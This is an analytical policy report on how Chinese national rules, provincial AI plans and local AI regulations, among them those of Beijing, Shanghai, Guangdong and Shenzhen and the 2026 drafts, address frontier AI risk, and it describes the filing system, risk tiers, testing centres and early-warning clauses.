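# Frontier AI risk in Chinese provincial and national policy, and what a national AI law may take from it

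## Who makes AI rules in China, and what counts as a frontier risk?

China regulates artificial intelligence through general laws on networks and data, ministry rules for particular kinds of AI service, provincial and city legislation, government plans and technical standards. It has no single, comprehensive national AI law. In July 2026 the national planning commission was still calling for faster work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

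Central ministries, provinces and cities have begun to write provisions on frontier AI risk into documents that differ widely in authority. Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI, or from specialised AI in dangerous fields. The harm can come from misuse, such as launching cyberattacks or making biological or chemical weapons, or from loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it.

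### The bodies that make the rules

Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which governs how other Chinese laws are made, puts all lawmaking under Communist Party leadership. In AI policy, the Party works largely through commissions of senior leaders. Two of them matter here, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 map of the American and Chinese bodies that deal with AI. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission oversees the internet regulator. The Central Science and Technology Commission coordinates large state programmes in AI and semiconductors and selects local policy experiments to extend elsewhere.

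The National People's Congress (NPC) is China's national legislature. Its full session passes "basic laws" on crime, civil matters and state institutions. Its Standing Committee passes most other laws, generally after reviewing a bill at three meetings, and an AI law would probably come from the Standing Committee. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues its own regulations and directs the ministries.

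The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the agency below the State Council that matters most to AI companies. It is the lead regulator of AI services and has authority over online information, algorithms and data. It is also a Party office under a second name. Its director since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen, runs the general office of the Party's cyberspace commission and is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. These Party ties partly explain why China's binding AI rules focus so much on what chatbots tell people.

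Other ministries also have roles in AI policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards. In April 2026, it and nine other institutions issued measures on the ethics review of AI projects, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and runs innovation policy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission, steers investment and computing infrastructure. The police and state security ministries deal with cybercrime and intelligence.

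The leading role in AI policy has shifted among these agencies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) identifies the science ministry as the leader from 2017 to early 2020, when the aim was fast growth with little regulation. The CAC then took over during the crackdown on technology companies. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and China's leaders concluded that the country had fallen behind, the NDRC gained influence alongside the CAC. None of these agencies both specialises in assessing the risks of frontier models and has authority over them. Asia Society's analysts consider this China's main institutional weakness in the field.

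In provinces and cities, governments issue plans and rules, while people's congresses pass legally binding local regulations. The congresses do so often, and Cao (2025), in *More than 5,000 new regulations enacted at local level in 10 years*, counted 323 cities with legislative power. An ordinary city may use that power only for matters such as urban management, environmental protection and community-level governance, and needs its province's approval. Special economic zones such as Shenzhen and Xiamen have broader powers because the NPC has authorised them to adapt national laws within the zone.

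### What each kind of document can do

The table runs roughly from the strongest instrument to the weakest.

| Instrument | Issued by | Force | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone, nationwide | AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binds nationwide, below laws | No AI-specific one as of April 2026 |
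| Ministry rule | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC | Binds nationwide, within the issuer's remit | Interim measures on generative AI (2023) |
| Local regulation | Provincial or city people's congress | Binds in that place only | Shanghai's regulation on promoting the AI industry (2022) |
| Mandatory standard | National standards authorities | Binds on a technical point | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
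| Policy document | Any level of government | Directs officials and money; seldom binds companies | New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) |
| Voluntary standard | National standards authorities | No force of its own | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services |

The top level of the table, national law, contains little that is specific to AI. The Cybersecurity Law had no article on AI safety and development until it was amended on 28 October 2025 (Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊*, 2025). *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview from April 2026, describes AI-specific regulation below that level as ministry rules and lesser documents based on three general laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

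Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry rule may not add to the obligations of citizens or organisations unless a law, or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council, gives it grounds. Rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) therefore open with a list of the texts they are based on. The CAC's draft rules on human-like AI companions, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), name five statutes and then several State Council regulations, including one on network data security. If the CAC or the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wanted to make laboratories hold back a dangerous model, it would have to find grounds in texts like these, which were mostly written with data and networks in mind.

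Local legislatures may regulate matters that the state has not yet regulated, as Shenzhen and Shanghai did with AI in 2022. Both cities wrote their regulations mainly to promote industry, though Shenzhen's also calls for an AI ethics council to develop safety standards, according to the University of Essex. Localities may not create crimes or alter the basic civil system, and any local provision that contradicts a later national law or State Council regulation becomes void.

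Ministry rules and local regulations have no fixed ranking. If the two conflict and it is unclear which applies, the question goes to the State Council. It can choose the local regulation itself, but if it prefers the ministry rule, it has to refer the question to the NPC Standing Committee.

Policy documents and standards sit outside this ranking, and people outside China often overestimate or underestimate them. The 2017 AI plan did not bind companies, but it prompted ministries, provinces and investors to act. Mandatory national standards have the prefix "GB", and recommended ones have "GB/T". A recommended standard can still have force in practice if a regulator uses it to decide whom to approve, as happens with generative AI.

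### Frontier risk and the word *anquan*

The idea of frontier risk came into Chinese debates partly from abroad. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) took its scope from the 2023 British AI Safety Summit, which covered highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as AI for bioengineering. It left out low-risk narrow systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo, and general-purpose models behind the frontier. Its examples of frontier models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, have long since been overtaken, so a rule that defined the frontier by naming models would soon fail to cover the most capable ones.

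Chinese official texts rarely use the category "frontier risk". They refer to *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". In English-language AI debates, safety usually means protecting people from harm that AI systems cause, through accident or misuse, and security means protecting the systems themselves from attack. In Chinese government usage, *anquan* also includes the security of the state and of the information that circulates in it. Securing that information is called content security, which for AI means keeping output within Chinese law and official values.

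The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so translators have to guess which is intended. The voluntary standard in the table, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025) from the state market regulator SAMR, has the official English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service" on its cover. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the same text as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which is also a correct translation.

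In Chinese policy, *anquan* can mean something very different from what an English reader would call AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网新闻信息服务新技术新应用安全评估管理规定* (2017) set up "*anquan* assessments" for new technology in online news. Officials were to grade each product by its bearing on news and public opinion, its capacity for social mobilisation, and the resulting content risk. The definition does not cover systems that escape their operators' control.

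But *anquan* clauses are not always about censorship. CAICT, a think tank and testing body under MIIT, uses the word for a range of problems. The newsletter ChinAI translated a CAICT report under the title "AI Safety/Security", and the translator highlighted findings that included a Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack, and a flaw that could make DeepSeek's R1 model reason without stopping. Experts led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge also used the CAC's own World Internet Conference to release a report on AI risks to international security and "even human survival", according to AI Safety in China.

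### Three questions to ask of any clause

Neither the word "safety" nor the issuing body is enough to establish what a clause on "AI safety" is about, so it helps to check three things: which harm it concerns (such as forbidden content, hacking, weapons, or an AI system that escapes human control), who must act (a company, a laboratory, a ministry, or only "the state"), and what happens if they fail to.

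Article 3 of the CAC's draft rules on human-like AI includes the goal of preventing "abuse and loss of control" (滥用失控). The phrase resembles the language of frontier risk, but it probably refers to companion apps behaving harmfully toward their users rather than AI systems escaping human control, because the rules cover products that imitate a human personality and engage the public emotionally. The article directs the state to supervise these services in a tolerant and graded way, and it specifies no consequence for failure. It indicates the regulator's attitude but requires nothing of companies, though other parts of the draft may.

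### The 2023 measures and the filing system

Later measures build on the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services). The CAC and six other central bodies, including the NDRC, MIIT and the police ministry, jointly issued it in July 2023 after softening a much stricter draft. It took effect on 15 August.

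The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), cited here in AGORA's English text, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The first duty on providers is to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out prohibited content, including incitement to subversion, obscenity and false information. Providers must also use lawfully sourced training data, guard against discrimination and protect what users type in. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. If users use the service for illegal purposes, the provider must warn them, restrict their use or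 cut them off, and report the misuse. This last duty would cover someone seeking help with a cyberattack or a weapon, so the measures do address catastrophic misuse, but only as part of illegal activity in general.

Article 17 contains the main control. A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase close to the CAC's 2017 criteria, must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Out of this the CAC has built a filing system with two tracks:

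- A company offering its own generative AI service applies through the local cyberspace office and completes a filing with the CAC in Beijing.
- A company whose product merely calls a model that has already been through filing, for instance through a programming interface, registers with the local office alone.

Either way, the product must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had registered, including 133 filings and 224 registrations in the preceding two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). These totals don't count models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) pointed out. Foreign firms go through the same process. Apple completed filing for Apple Intelligence on tablets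 and laptops, according to a November 2026 headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). In Beijing, the city with the most filings, the average wait had fallen to two months by February 2026, according to city officials cited in GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

The assessment gives companies that want their filings to succeed a strong reason to follow the voluntary standard. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published a first version in February 2024, covering training data, the model and the provider's security measures. 贾, in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, observed that the standard was not mandatory but gave companies a reference for assessing their services and gave officials a reference for judging them.

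It is not entirely clear whether filing amounts to a licence. It is nominally a notification, and 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, found that scholars still disagree about the legal nature of the older algorithm filing. Asia Society's analysts call the system the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI, which seems closer to how companies experience it.

Under Article 21, regulators punish breaches with the penalties in the parent laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Regulators do enforce the rules, mostly over content and paperwork. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses, the Party's cyberspace office dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information,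 according to Merits & Tree's July 2026 digest.

Article 17 answers the second and third questions well, because it names the provider and the provider can lose its service. Its answer to the first has little to do with frontier risk, because a service's ability to influence public opinion triggers the assessment, regardless of what the underlying model can do. A modest chatbot with a large audience has to file, while a laboratory can train and run a far more dangerous system internally without being subject to the measures.

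## Which frontier-risk measures appear in provincial AI policies?

Beijing's city government published a policy on general AI in May 2023, before the CAC's generative AI measures took effect. A few weeks earlier, the Politburo, a body of 24 senior Party leaders, had called for China to develop "general artificial intelligence" and guard against its risks. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* reports that no previous Politburo readout had promoted such systems. Shanghai and Guangdong issued their own policies that autumn. *The State of AI Safety in China* counts six provincial-level governments that had policies on general AI, large models or AI development by May 2024: Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang, Anhui and Fujian.

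The Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能, can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with roughly the full range of human abilities, or general-purpose AI such as a large language model. As Heide notes, the state-run *Economic Daily* explained the Politburo's phrase as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which doesn't settle which meaning was intended. The ambiguity matters most in Guangdong, where the provincial government promised to watch for disasters arising from general AI.

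Local governments wrote these policies mainly to build an AI industry (Ng, 2024, *AI Policy in China*), and safety provisions take up a small part of each.

### The policies of 2023

The Beijing Municipal Government (2023) set out 21 measures, most of which deal with computing power, training data, model development and uses of AI in fields such as medicine and finance. The last four cover "inclusive and prudential supervision". Under these, the city would run regulatory pilots in its Zhongguancun technology zone, help companies through security assessment and algorithm filing, strengthen data protection, and set up a public platform for the ethics of scientific work. Measure 9, in the model development section, adds an open platform for evaluating large models. According to Heide, the city wanted independent non-profit organisations to create the benchmarks.

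Heide also found support in Beijing for work on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), which means getting a model to do what people actually want. He was summarising two city documents, the measures and an industry partnership plan, and does not say which one contains the phrase. The official English version of the measures does not mention alignment, and its measure on algorithms lists parallel training and "cognitive reasoning methodologies". Either the phrase comes from the partnership plan or the translators left it out. In both cases, a phrase in a research agenda is weak evidence that the city was worried about AI escaping human control.

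Shanghai's policy is shorter, with 11 measures. Five city bodies issued it, including the finance bureau and the Party's local cyberspace office. The full text is in 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）* (2023). It is dated 20 October 2023, but the city released it on 7 November, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5*.

Guangdong's provincial government followed on 13 November with 22 measures. It aimed for a core AI industry worth over 300 billion yuan by 2025, twice the 2022 figure, and more than 2,000 AI companies, according to InvestHK's *Guangdong issued “22 Implementation Opinions” on development of the General Artificial Intelligence*. The policy's safety provisions go further than Beijing's or Shanghai's.

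Other places offered less on safety. *多地竞跑AI大模型赛道* (齐, 2023), an article in the trade newspaper *China Electronics News*, reports that Fujian's government promised better governance of science and technology ethics and "inclusive and prudent" supervision (包容审慎监管), a stock phrase for light regulation of new industries. The government also planned to train officials in AI and set up an expert committee to study long-term strategic questions. The committee could take up frontier risk, but its stated job was to advise on industrial strategy and technology.

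Anhui's three-year plan of October 2023 focused on computing platforms, open data, large models, new applications and attracting companies, according to Xinhua's *East China's Anhui to boost artificial intelligence innovations* (2023). Zhejiang issued a general AI development policy late in 2023. Concordia AI's newsletter also lists the city of Chengdu as having a policy on large models or AGI. 齐 reports one measure from Chengdu, a voucher scheme for computing power worth up to 10 million yuan a year in total.

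### Concordia AI's seven kinds of measure

Concordia AI's 2024 report sorts the safety-relevant measures in these policies into seven kinds, which the table applies to the three main AI hubs. The Shanghai column follows the official Chinese text, and the Beijing column follows the official English version except where it cites Heide. The Guangdong column relies on 齐 and Concordia AI, who described the policy in some detail but may have omitted a measure, so "none reported" there is weaker evidence of absence than "none" in the Shanghai column.

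| Kind of measure | Beijing | Shanghai | Guangdong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Research on "intent alignment", according to Heide | None | None reported |
| Early warning | None | None | Monitoring, warning and assessment of risks and disasters from general AI |
| International cooperation | None | Exchanges on large models in the Lingang free-trade area | Work on international standards |
| Supervision before deployment | Help with security assessment and filing | Help with security assessment and filing | Supervision by risk tier, with no reported duty before release |
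| Ethics | Public platform and training | Ethics as one subject of model testing | Research and safety norms covering ethics, jobs and privacy |
| Testing and evaluation | Open platform for evaluating models | National-level testing centre | Testing and evaluation of models |
| Watermarking | None | None | Support for watermarking technology |

Testing is the only kind of measure that clearly appears in substantial form in all three places. Early warning and watermarking appear only in Guangdong.

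I would be careful about reading the table as a count of frontier-risk measures, because most of its entries concern something milder.

 

Shanghai's entry under international cooperation, for example, is a single clause that encourages the Lingang area to explore exchanges on large models and doesn't mention safety. Beijing's and Shanghai's entries under supervision before deployment are measures to help companies through the CAC's assessment and filing process, which mainly screens for forbidden content.

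### Guangdong's risk tiers and early warning

Guangdong's government planned to sort AI applications by their level of risk, the setting they are used in and how widely their effects spread, and to supervise "high, medium and low-risk applications" (高中低风险应用) differently. 齐 reports no definition of the three tiers, no list of applications in each and no agency in charge of the sorting, so the clause is closer to an instruction to design a system than to a working system.

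The tiers classify applications rather than models. This could help with some kinds of misuse. If the same model powered both a shopping assistant and a tool for designing proteins, officials could leave the first alone and examine the second closely. But a model that a laboratory has trained and not yet released has no application, so it would presumably fall into no tier. The CAC's filing system does not cover such models either.

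Another clause comes closer to frontier risk than anything else in the three hubs' policies. In it, the province commits to scientific "monitoring, early warning and assessment" (监测、预警和评估) of "hidden risks and disasters" (风险隐患和灾害) that general AI and its applications produce. The word for disasters, 灾害, is the ordinary term for events such as floods and earthquakes. Concordia AI translated it as "catastrophes" in its 2023 newsletter and as "disasters" in its 2024 report. "Catastrophes" sounds much more like the vocabulary of AI safety researchers.

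The clause addresses the harm better than it addresses responsibility or enforcement. "Disasters" from general AI is broad enough to cover both an AI-assisted biological attack and a system that its operators can't stop. It could also cover much smaller problems, and the surrounding text suggests that it does, since the preceding sentence is about a platform to combat AI fraud and the clause goes on to promise timely responses to problems in the use of AI. In 齐's account, the province promotes "coordinated governance," but no department is named. The account includes no duty for companies to supply information and no penalty for withholding it.

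The lack of a duty to report is probably the most serious omission in practice. Early warning depends on measurements, which for frontier AI would include a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or signs during testing that it resists shutdown. The developer usually holds that information. Without a duty to report, provincial officials could monitor only what companies volunteered or what had already gone wrong in public. A policy document is a poor tool for creating such a duty, so the province would need a binding regulation or national rules.

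Guangdong also planned to write safety norms on technology ethics, employment, data privacy and "moral awareness", and to take part in setting international standards. The subjects listed for the norms concern ordinary social effects of AI, though the norms might eventually cover dangerous capabilities too.

### Shanghai's testing centre

Shanghai's policy is narrower, with no risk tiers or early warning. Its main safety provision, in Measure 2, is for a "national-level" (国家级) centre to test and verify large models, focusing on performance, safety, ethics and compatibility. The same measure supports Shanghai organisations in leading or joining work on national standards for large models.

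This clause is vaguer about harm than Guangdong's. It does not define *anquan*, the word it uses for safety, so the centre could satisfy the clause by testing chatbots for politically forbidden answers, without testing whether a model can help make a pathogen. A centre that tests for all four properties could also easily spend most of its time on performance and compatibility, which have nothing to do with safety.

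Shanghai undertakes to build the testing centre and "encourages" (鼓励) model developers to test there. A developer that declines faces no penalty. But under measure 6, the city supports its state-owned companies and public institutions in giving priority to large-model products that have gone through testing and evaluation. The measure doesn't specify where the testing has to happen, though the new centre would be an obvious place. For a company that wants to sell to Shanghai's hospitals or state firms, this priority might be a stronger incentive than the city's encouragement.

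So Guangdong's clause names a graver harm, but Shanghai's is more likely to change what a company does. If the Shanghai centre tested for dangerous capabilities, Shanghai's provision would be more useful than Guangdong's, since officials can't give early warning of a danger that nobody has measured. Concordia AI suggested at the time that the centre might become the forerunner of a national institution like the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States were then creating.

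Measure 10 ties the city's policy to the national filing system. Officials were to keep in regular contact with services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, advise them on compliance and help them complete security assessment and filing. They could also explore new forms of regulation in districts where AI companies cluster. Beijing's measures 18 and 19 are very similar. For companies, this is mostly a service, because it helps them launch legally sooner.

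### How much of each policy concerns safety?

A generous count for Beijing includes five of its 21 measures: measure 9, on evaluation, and the four on supervision. The count is generous because the official English version of measure 9 doesn't mention safety, and one of the supervision measures mainly gives companies room to experiment.

Two of Shanghai's 11 measures deal mainly with testing or supervision. Both are short, and together they make up roughly an eighth of the text. Guangdong's share is harder to estimate. As a rough guess, its provisions on tiers, early warning, fraud, norms, testing and watermarking might make up between a tenth and a fifth of the policy.

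The shares become tiny if only provisions aimed at severe harm count. Guangdong's early-warning clause qualifies on a natural reading, and Beijing's phrase on intent alignment might. Whether the testing provisions in both cities qualify would depend on what the testers chose to look for. The remaining provisions concern content, data, fraud, general ethics or help with paperwork.

The money in Shanghai's policy also goes to development. Developers renting computing power through the city's scheduling system could get back up to 10% of the rent, and the city offered special rewards for major results. The measure on the testing centre does not specify a sum.

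### Local plans under "AI Plus"

In 2024, national policy shifted its emphasis toward using AI across the economy. That year's Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of priorities, introduced an "AI+" initiative for this purpose and did not mention AGI or large models. In 2025, the State Council turned the initiative into a policy for adopting AI in nearly every industry and part of society through 2035.

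Local governments had already begun to move in this direction. In July 2024, the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform issued its own plan, the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)*, which covers fields from robotics and healthcare to Party propaganda, surveillance and censorship. The Guangdong Provincial Government's next major AI policy, *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries* (2024), came only seven months after the province's early-warning clause. Its main aim was to raise Guangdong's computing power by 50% between 2025 and 2027.

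The later plans put large sums into adoption. In July 2025, Shanghai's measures for expanding the use of AI (*上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施*) offered a billion yuan in vouchers, made up of 600 million for computing power, 300 million for using models and 100 million for training data. Anhui revised its general AI policy the following month and offered to pay 20% of the development cost of outstanding applications, up to a million yuan each, according to Taibo's *Anhui Province issues Several Policies for Building a High Ground for Innovation* (2025). Hunan's plan for carrying out the State Council's policy sets a target of about 200 typical applications by 2027, according to Taibo's *The Implementation Plan for Implementing the State Council's "Artificial Intelligence+" Action* (2025).

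The 2026 plans follow the same pattern. 王 (2026) reported that Beijing launched nine "actions" in January to push its core AI industry past a trillion yuan within two years. Guangzhou's March plan promotes AI in medicine, education, culture, city management and government services, according to GMT8 Press (2026). Guangdong's provincial action plan includes 63 applications in seven areas, according to HKTDC's *Guangdong Unveils Action Plan for AI-Powered Development Across All Scenarios*.

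These headline contents include neither early warning of AI disasters nor supervision by risk tier. Their absence in 2026 is weak evidence that Guangdong has dropped them, because summaries of Chinese industrial plans tend to skip safety provisions. For example, InvestHK's account of the 2023 policy, which came from the provincial newspaper *Nanfang Daily*, covers computing power, data and industrial targets at length but omits both clauses, although both were in the policy. It is safer to say that the province no longer advertises early warning, if it ever did. Shanghai's 2023 measures covered a period that ended in 2025.

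Support for model testing has continued. In February 2025, draft measures for Zhongguancun Science City, part of Beijing's main technology district, offered support for national-level platforms for evaluating large models and for "safety and ethics" (安全伦理). The same sentence also covers platforms for evaluating chips and checking that hardware and software work together, so here too testing serves industry as much as safety. The draft measures also include up to 300 million yuan a year in computing subsidies.

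Help with filing has also continued, and in one part of Beijing it may now include cash payments. Under draft "AI Plus" measures for Beijing's sub-centre from October 2025, a company could receive up to a million yuan if it newly completed the CAC's generative AI filing and its product worked well in use. A company that filed an algorithm for synthetic media could receive up to 200,000 yuan. These payments would give companies another reason to go through a national safety procedure, but they reward having a product on the market, so a company that held back a dangerous model wouldn't receive one.

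A joint laboratory for generative AI safety and development, named for the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area (GBA), opened in Shenzhen in September 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *GBA lab for generative AI safety and development inaugurated* (2025). Government departments and companies including Tencent and the carmaker Xpeng attended the ceremony. As its name suggests, the laboratory is meant to serve both safety and development, and its opening alone is not evidence of work on catastrophic risk.

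AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) also appear in the newer plans, mostly as products to support. Shanghai's data vouchers cover companies that develop agents. The draft for Beijing's sub-centre would support standards for how agents communicate with each other, which are mainly meant to make products work together.

The word *anquan* (safety and security) can also mislead in these plans when it refers to a field in which officials want people to use AI, rather than to the safety of AI itself. In April 2025, for example, Guangdong published a first list of "AI Plus" applications in four sectors: manufacturing, education, medicine and *anquan*.

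Guangdong's March 2025 measures on AI and robotics, which Laoyaoba reproduced, also introduce a different way of dividing responsibility for AI. Whoever manages an industry also manages the use of AI in it (管行业管人工智能应用), and a provincial mechanism coordinates departments. This specifies who must act more clearly than the early-warning clause does. Health officials, for example, would answer for AI in hospitals, and transport officials for AI on the roads. The principle suits specialised systems reasonably well, but a general-purpose model that could help with both cyberattacks and chemical weapons belongs to no single industry, so it has no obvious supervisor.

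## What do local AI regulations add to these policies?

A local regulation can impose duties on companies, which the plans described so far seldom do. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first two regulations on AI as a whole in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and a larger group of provinces and cities followed in 2026. All of these texts mainly aim to promote the AI industry. Their safety provisions go further than the plans, chiefly by requiring a risk assessment before a product goes into use, but few of these provisions concern the most capable models.

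### Shenzhen and Shanghai in 2022

Shenzhen's congress adopted its AI regulation on 30 August 2022. CSET's English version, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), includes the city's official explanation of why it wanted the regulation. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress adopted the *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022) on 22 September.

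Both cities provided for an ethics committee. Shanghai's is a panel of experts that drafts guidelines, advises companies and officials, and assesses the risks of AI in areas such as health and public security. Shenzhen's has a somewhat stronger role, because it may also "assess and supervise" how companies carry out ethics and security norms. Neither regulation gives its committee the power to stop a project. Shenzhen's industry department, which is responsible for developing the AI industry, also does the committee's daily work.

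Both regulations also introduced graded supervision, in which stricter rules apply to riskier uses. Shenzhen requires an assessment and a risk warning in advance for high-risk applications, and only disclosure in advance and tracking afterwards for the rest. Shanghai lists high-risk products and services and reviews them for compliance. Neither text defines "high-risk", and both leave the details to the city government. Guangdong's 2023 policy used the same three criteria as Shenzhen's regulation (level of risk, setting and scope of influence), so the province probably took its risk tiers from Shenzhen.

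Shanghai went further in tolerating minor faults. Article 65 lets city departments list minor offences in AI development that carry no administrative penalty, and respond with criticism, guidance or a meeting instead. ITHome's *上海通过人工智能领域首部省级地方法规* (2022) presented this as permission for trial and error. Shenzhen has no such list, but its Article 44 lets companies run trials of low-risk products that no national or local standard covers yet, if the products meet advanced international standards. The article excludes areas involving national security, the public interest or personal safety. Officials might use these clauses to treat a late or careless risk assessment as a minor fault, though the clauses wouldn't excuse a catastrophe.

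### Shenzhen's safety articles

Shenzhen's regulation has the strongest safety content of the two, mainly because it combines a duty to assess risk with a reference to penalties. Shanghai's Article 67 bans much the same conduct as Shenzhen's Article 72 but attaches no penalty. The articles in Shenzhen that matter most for safety are these:

- **Article 36** has the city promote platforms for AI testing and certification, including security tests and assessments of ethical and security risk. It does not require developers to use them.
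- **Articles 63 and 64** set out principles, among them "security and controllability", and divide governance between government, industry bodies, companies and the public.
- **Article 65** creates the ethics committee.
- **Article 66** creates the risk tiers.
- **Article 67** has officials study the effects of AI on jobs, fairness and behaviour, partly through social experiments, and adjust industrial policy accordingly.
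- **Article 68** asks industry organisations to regulate their members.
- **Article 69** requires AI companies to put ethics and security norms into their staff codes and training. It also encourages them to prevent risks by technical means, including "technological confrontation", which might cover adversarial testing.
- **Article 70** encourages anyone to report violations to the industry department or an industry body. It contains no protection for employees who do so.
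- **Article 71** requires providers to explain, in terms the public can understand, algorithms used in public decisions or in commercial fields that involve the public interest.
- **Article 72** requires "relevant organizations or individuals" to assess the possible harm of AI products and services to national interests, public security, commercial order and personal rights. It then bans several kinds of conduct, from endangering national security to price discrimination.

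Article 72 is the most relevant to frontier risk. It bans products and services that endanger national security or the public interest, which would plausibly cover a model that gave real help to someone building a biological weapon. The article also applies to organisations that do AI research, whereas the CAC's 2023 measures exempt developers that offer nothing to the public. A Shenzhen laboratory might therefore have to assess a model before release.

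But the article requires little in practice. It does not specify an assessment method, a threshold at which a developer must stop, or an office that must receive the result. Developers must assess "AI products and services", so a laboratory could argue that the requirement does not cover a model it uses only internally. For penalties, the article refers to the Civil Code and to national laws on state security, personal information and consumer rights. Selling an unsafe product may well break one of those laws, but skipping the risk assessment may not, and the regulation sets no fine of its own for doing so.

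### The wave of 2026

By October 2026, AI bills in eight places had reached stages ranging from public consultation to a final vote, according to *AI立法地方探路* (张, 张 and 李, 2026), a survey in the magazine *Liaowang*. In Suzhou, one of the eight, the city's congress adopted its regulation on 1 September, Jiangsu's provincial congress approved it on 30 September, and it took effect on 1 December, according to Xinhua Daily's *江苏首部人工智能专项地方性法规出台* (2026). The regulation has 61 articles and lists "secure and controllable" among its principles, but accounts of it concentrate on industry. TMTPost's *江苏首部人工智能专项地方性法规在苏州出台* (2026) describes shared supplies of data, computing and electricity, support for companies and wider use of AI, and mentions no safety duties.

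Hangzhou had also adopted a narrower regulation on robots with "embodied" AI, which perceives and acts through a physical body. The city's congress passed it on 29 December 2025, according to *China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics passed in Hangzhou* (2025). An earlier draft, *杭州市促进具身智能机器人产业发展条例（草案）* (2025), had a chapter on safety management.

Jiangsu's bill has advanced further than any other provincial AI bill. The newspaper 扬子晚报 (2026) reported in May that it grew out of two motions, each from ten deputies. The standing committee held a first reading on 29 July, and its legislative committee reported back on 30 November, according to Xinhua Daily (2026). Two days later, the standing committee passed several other regulations but sent the AI bill to the full provincial congress, 扬子晚报 reported. Standing committees usually pass local regulations themselves, so Jiangsu's leaders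 probably consider this one unusually important.

The table combines *Liaowang*'s coverage with fairly detailed local newspaper reports on three of the city drafts: 扬子晚报 on Nanjing's, *广州拟为人工智能立法* (曹 and 郭, 2026) on Guangzhou's, and *厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审* (蔡, 2026) on Xiamen's. "None reported" means these sources mention no such clause, though the full text may contain one.

| Place | Latest known stage | Reported safety clauses | Clauses on agents |
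|---|---|---|---|
| Suzhou | In force since 1 December 2026 | Safety governance, without details | None reported |
| Hangzhou, robots | In force since 1 May 2026 | Safety management chapter in the 2025 draft | Covers robots only |
| Jiangsu | Draft; sent to the full congress on 2 December 2026 | Ethics governance; explanation of algorithmic decisions; duties for generative AI providers | Support for the industry |
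| Nanjing | Draft; first reading reported on 30 June 2026 | Safety chapter; limited trials of uncertain technology; monitoring of job losses | Support for software firms that move into agents |
| Guangzhou | Revised draft; comment from 17 August 2026; third reading expected | Graded supervision; ban on some uses without a way to intervene | None reported |
| Xiamen | Draft; first reading on 26 August 2026 | Graded supervision | Support for agents built for particular industries |
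| Wuxi | Draft; at first-reading stage by October 2026 | Duties for generative AI providers | None reported |
| Hangzhou, general | Draft; comment from July 2026; first reading expected | Assessment of algorithms for fairness and explainability; limited trials; provider duties | None reported |
| Guangdong | Draft for submission; comment between July and September 2026 | None reported specifically | None reported |
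| Zhejiang and Fujian | No provincial bill in *Liaowang*'s survey | None reported | None reported |

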